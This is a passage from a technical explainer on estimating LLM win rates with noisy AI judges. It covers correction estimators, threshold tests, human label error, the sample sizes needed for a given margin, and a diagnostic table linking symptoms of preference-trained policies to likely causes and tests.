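Other estimators give narrower intervals from the same labels. One, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as an alternative to its own method, replaces each AI verdict with the human win rate among labelled pairs that received that verdict. In the example, people see a win in 89% of the pairs that the judge labels wins and 33% of those it labels losses. The estimate is $0.60 \times 0.89 + 0.40 \times 0.33$, or 67% again, but with 200 randomly chosen human labels its interval is about 61–72%. On real data, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this estimator, PPI++ and maximum likelihood gave intervals about a third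 as wide as the Rogan–Gladen correction's.

These narrower intervals require human labels from the current comparison. If the developer instead reuses labels from an older model that won 50% of the time, the two human win rates become 80% and 20%, and the estimate falls to 56%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 67% if the judge's error rates haven't changed. They may well have changed if the new policy writes longer answers and the judge favours longer ones, so fresh labels are safer for both methods.

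To test only whether the policy's win rate exceeds a threshold, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold for the judge's errors instead of adjusting the estimated win rate. If the judge agrees with humans on 85% of wins and 75% of losses, a human win rate of 50% corresponds to a judge-reported rate of 55%, so the policy has to score significantly above 55% to pass.

Human labels can contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these errors distort the judge's estimated accuracy, and that this can be corrected if the human error rates are known and the human and judge errors are independent. The errors are not independent when people and AI judges both favour long answers. Even without errors, people disagree with each other, which limits how often a judge can agree with them.

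### Sample sizes

For a win rate near 50%, a margin of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence takes

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}070$$

human comparisons, each on a different prompt. A margin of 10 points takes about 100, and a margin of 1 point about 9,600. The same numbers apply to the votes in each calibration bin and to each attribute in a matched-pair test. Detecting a real but small improvement takes more. If the true win rate is 53%, a developer needs about 2,200 comparisons for an 80% chance of a result that differs significantly from 50%.

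Reaching the 3-point margin in the worked example would take about 2,850 verdicts from an AI judge that agrees 80% of the time in each direction, even if the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly.

### From symptom to cause

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the last column gives the test that best separates the likely cause from the alternatives.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
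|---|---|---|
| Implied preferences are stronger than held-out vote shares | Overfitting to pairs with one label | Check whether earlier checkpoints are better calibrated |
| Implied preferences are weaker than carefully collected vote shares, especially on one-sided pairs | Random label flips | Ask the original annotators to confirm or withdraw a sample of their labels |
| The policy matches annotators' votes but favours one attribute in matched pairs | Shared annotator bias | Collect votes on the matched pairs from people with reason to ignore the attribute |
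| Accuracy collapses when responses are paraphrased | The policy has learned wording instead of content | Score the same paraphrases with a separate reward model trained on the same labels |
| Estimates shift when pair frequencies change | A limited policy class, or disagreement between annotators | Train a flexible reward model on both versions and see whether it shifts too |
| Estimates are good on dataset pairs but poor on the policy's own answers | Poor coverage | Label pairs sampled from the policy, retrain and measure again |
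| Nearly all answers to a contested question take one side | A small $\beta$ or a lopsided reference policy | Remove the effects of $\beta$ and the reference, then compare with the vote |
| The win rate is high with the AI judge that labelled the data but not with people | AI-judge bias | Have people judge a random sample of the same comparisons |
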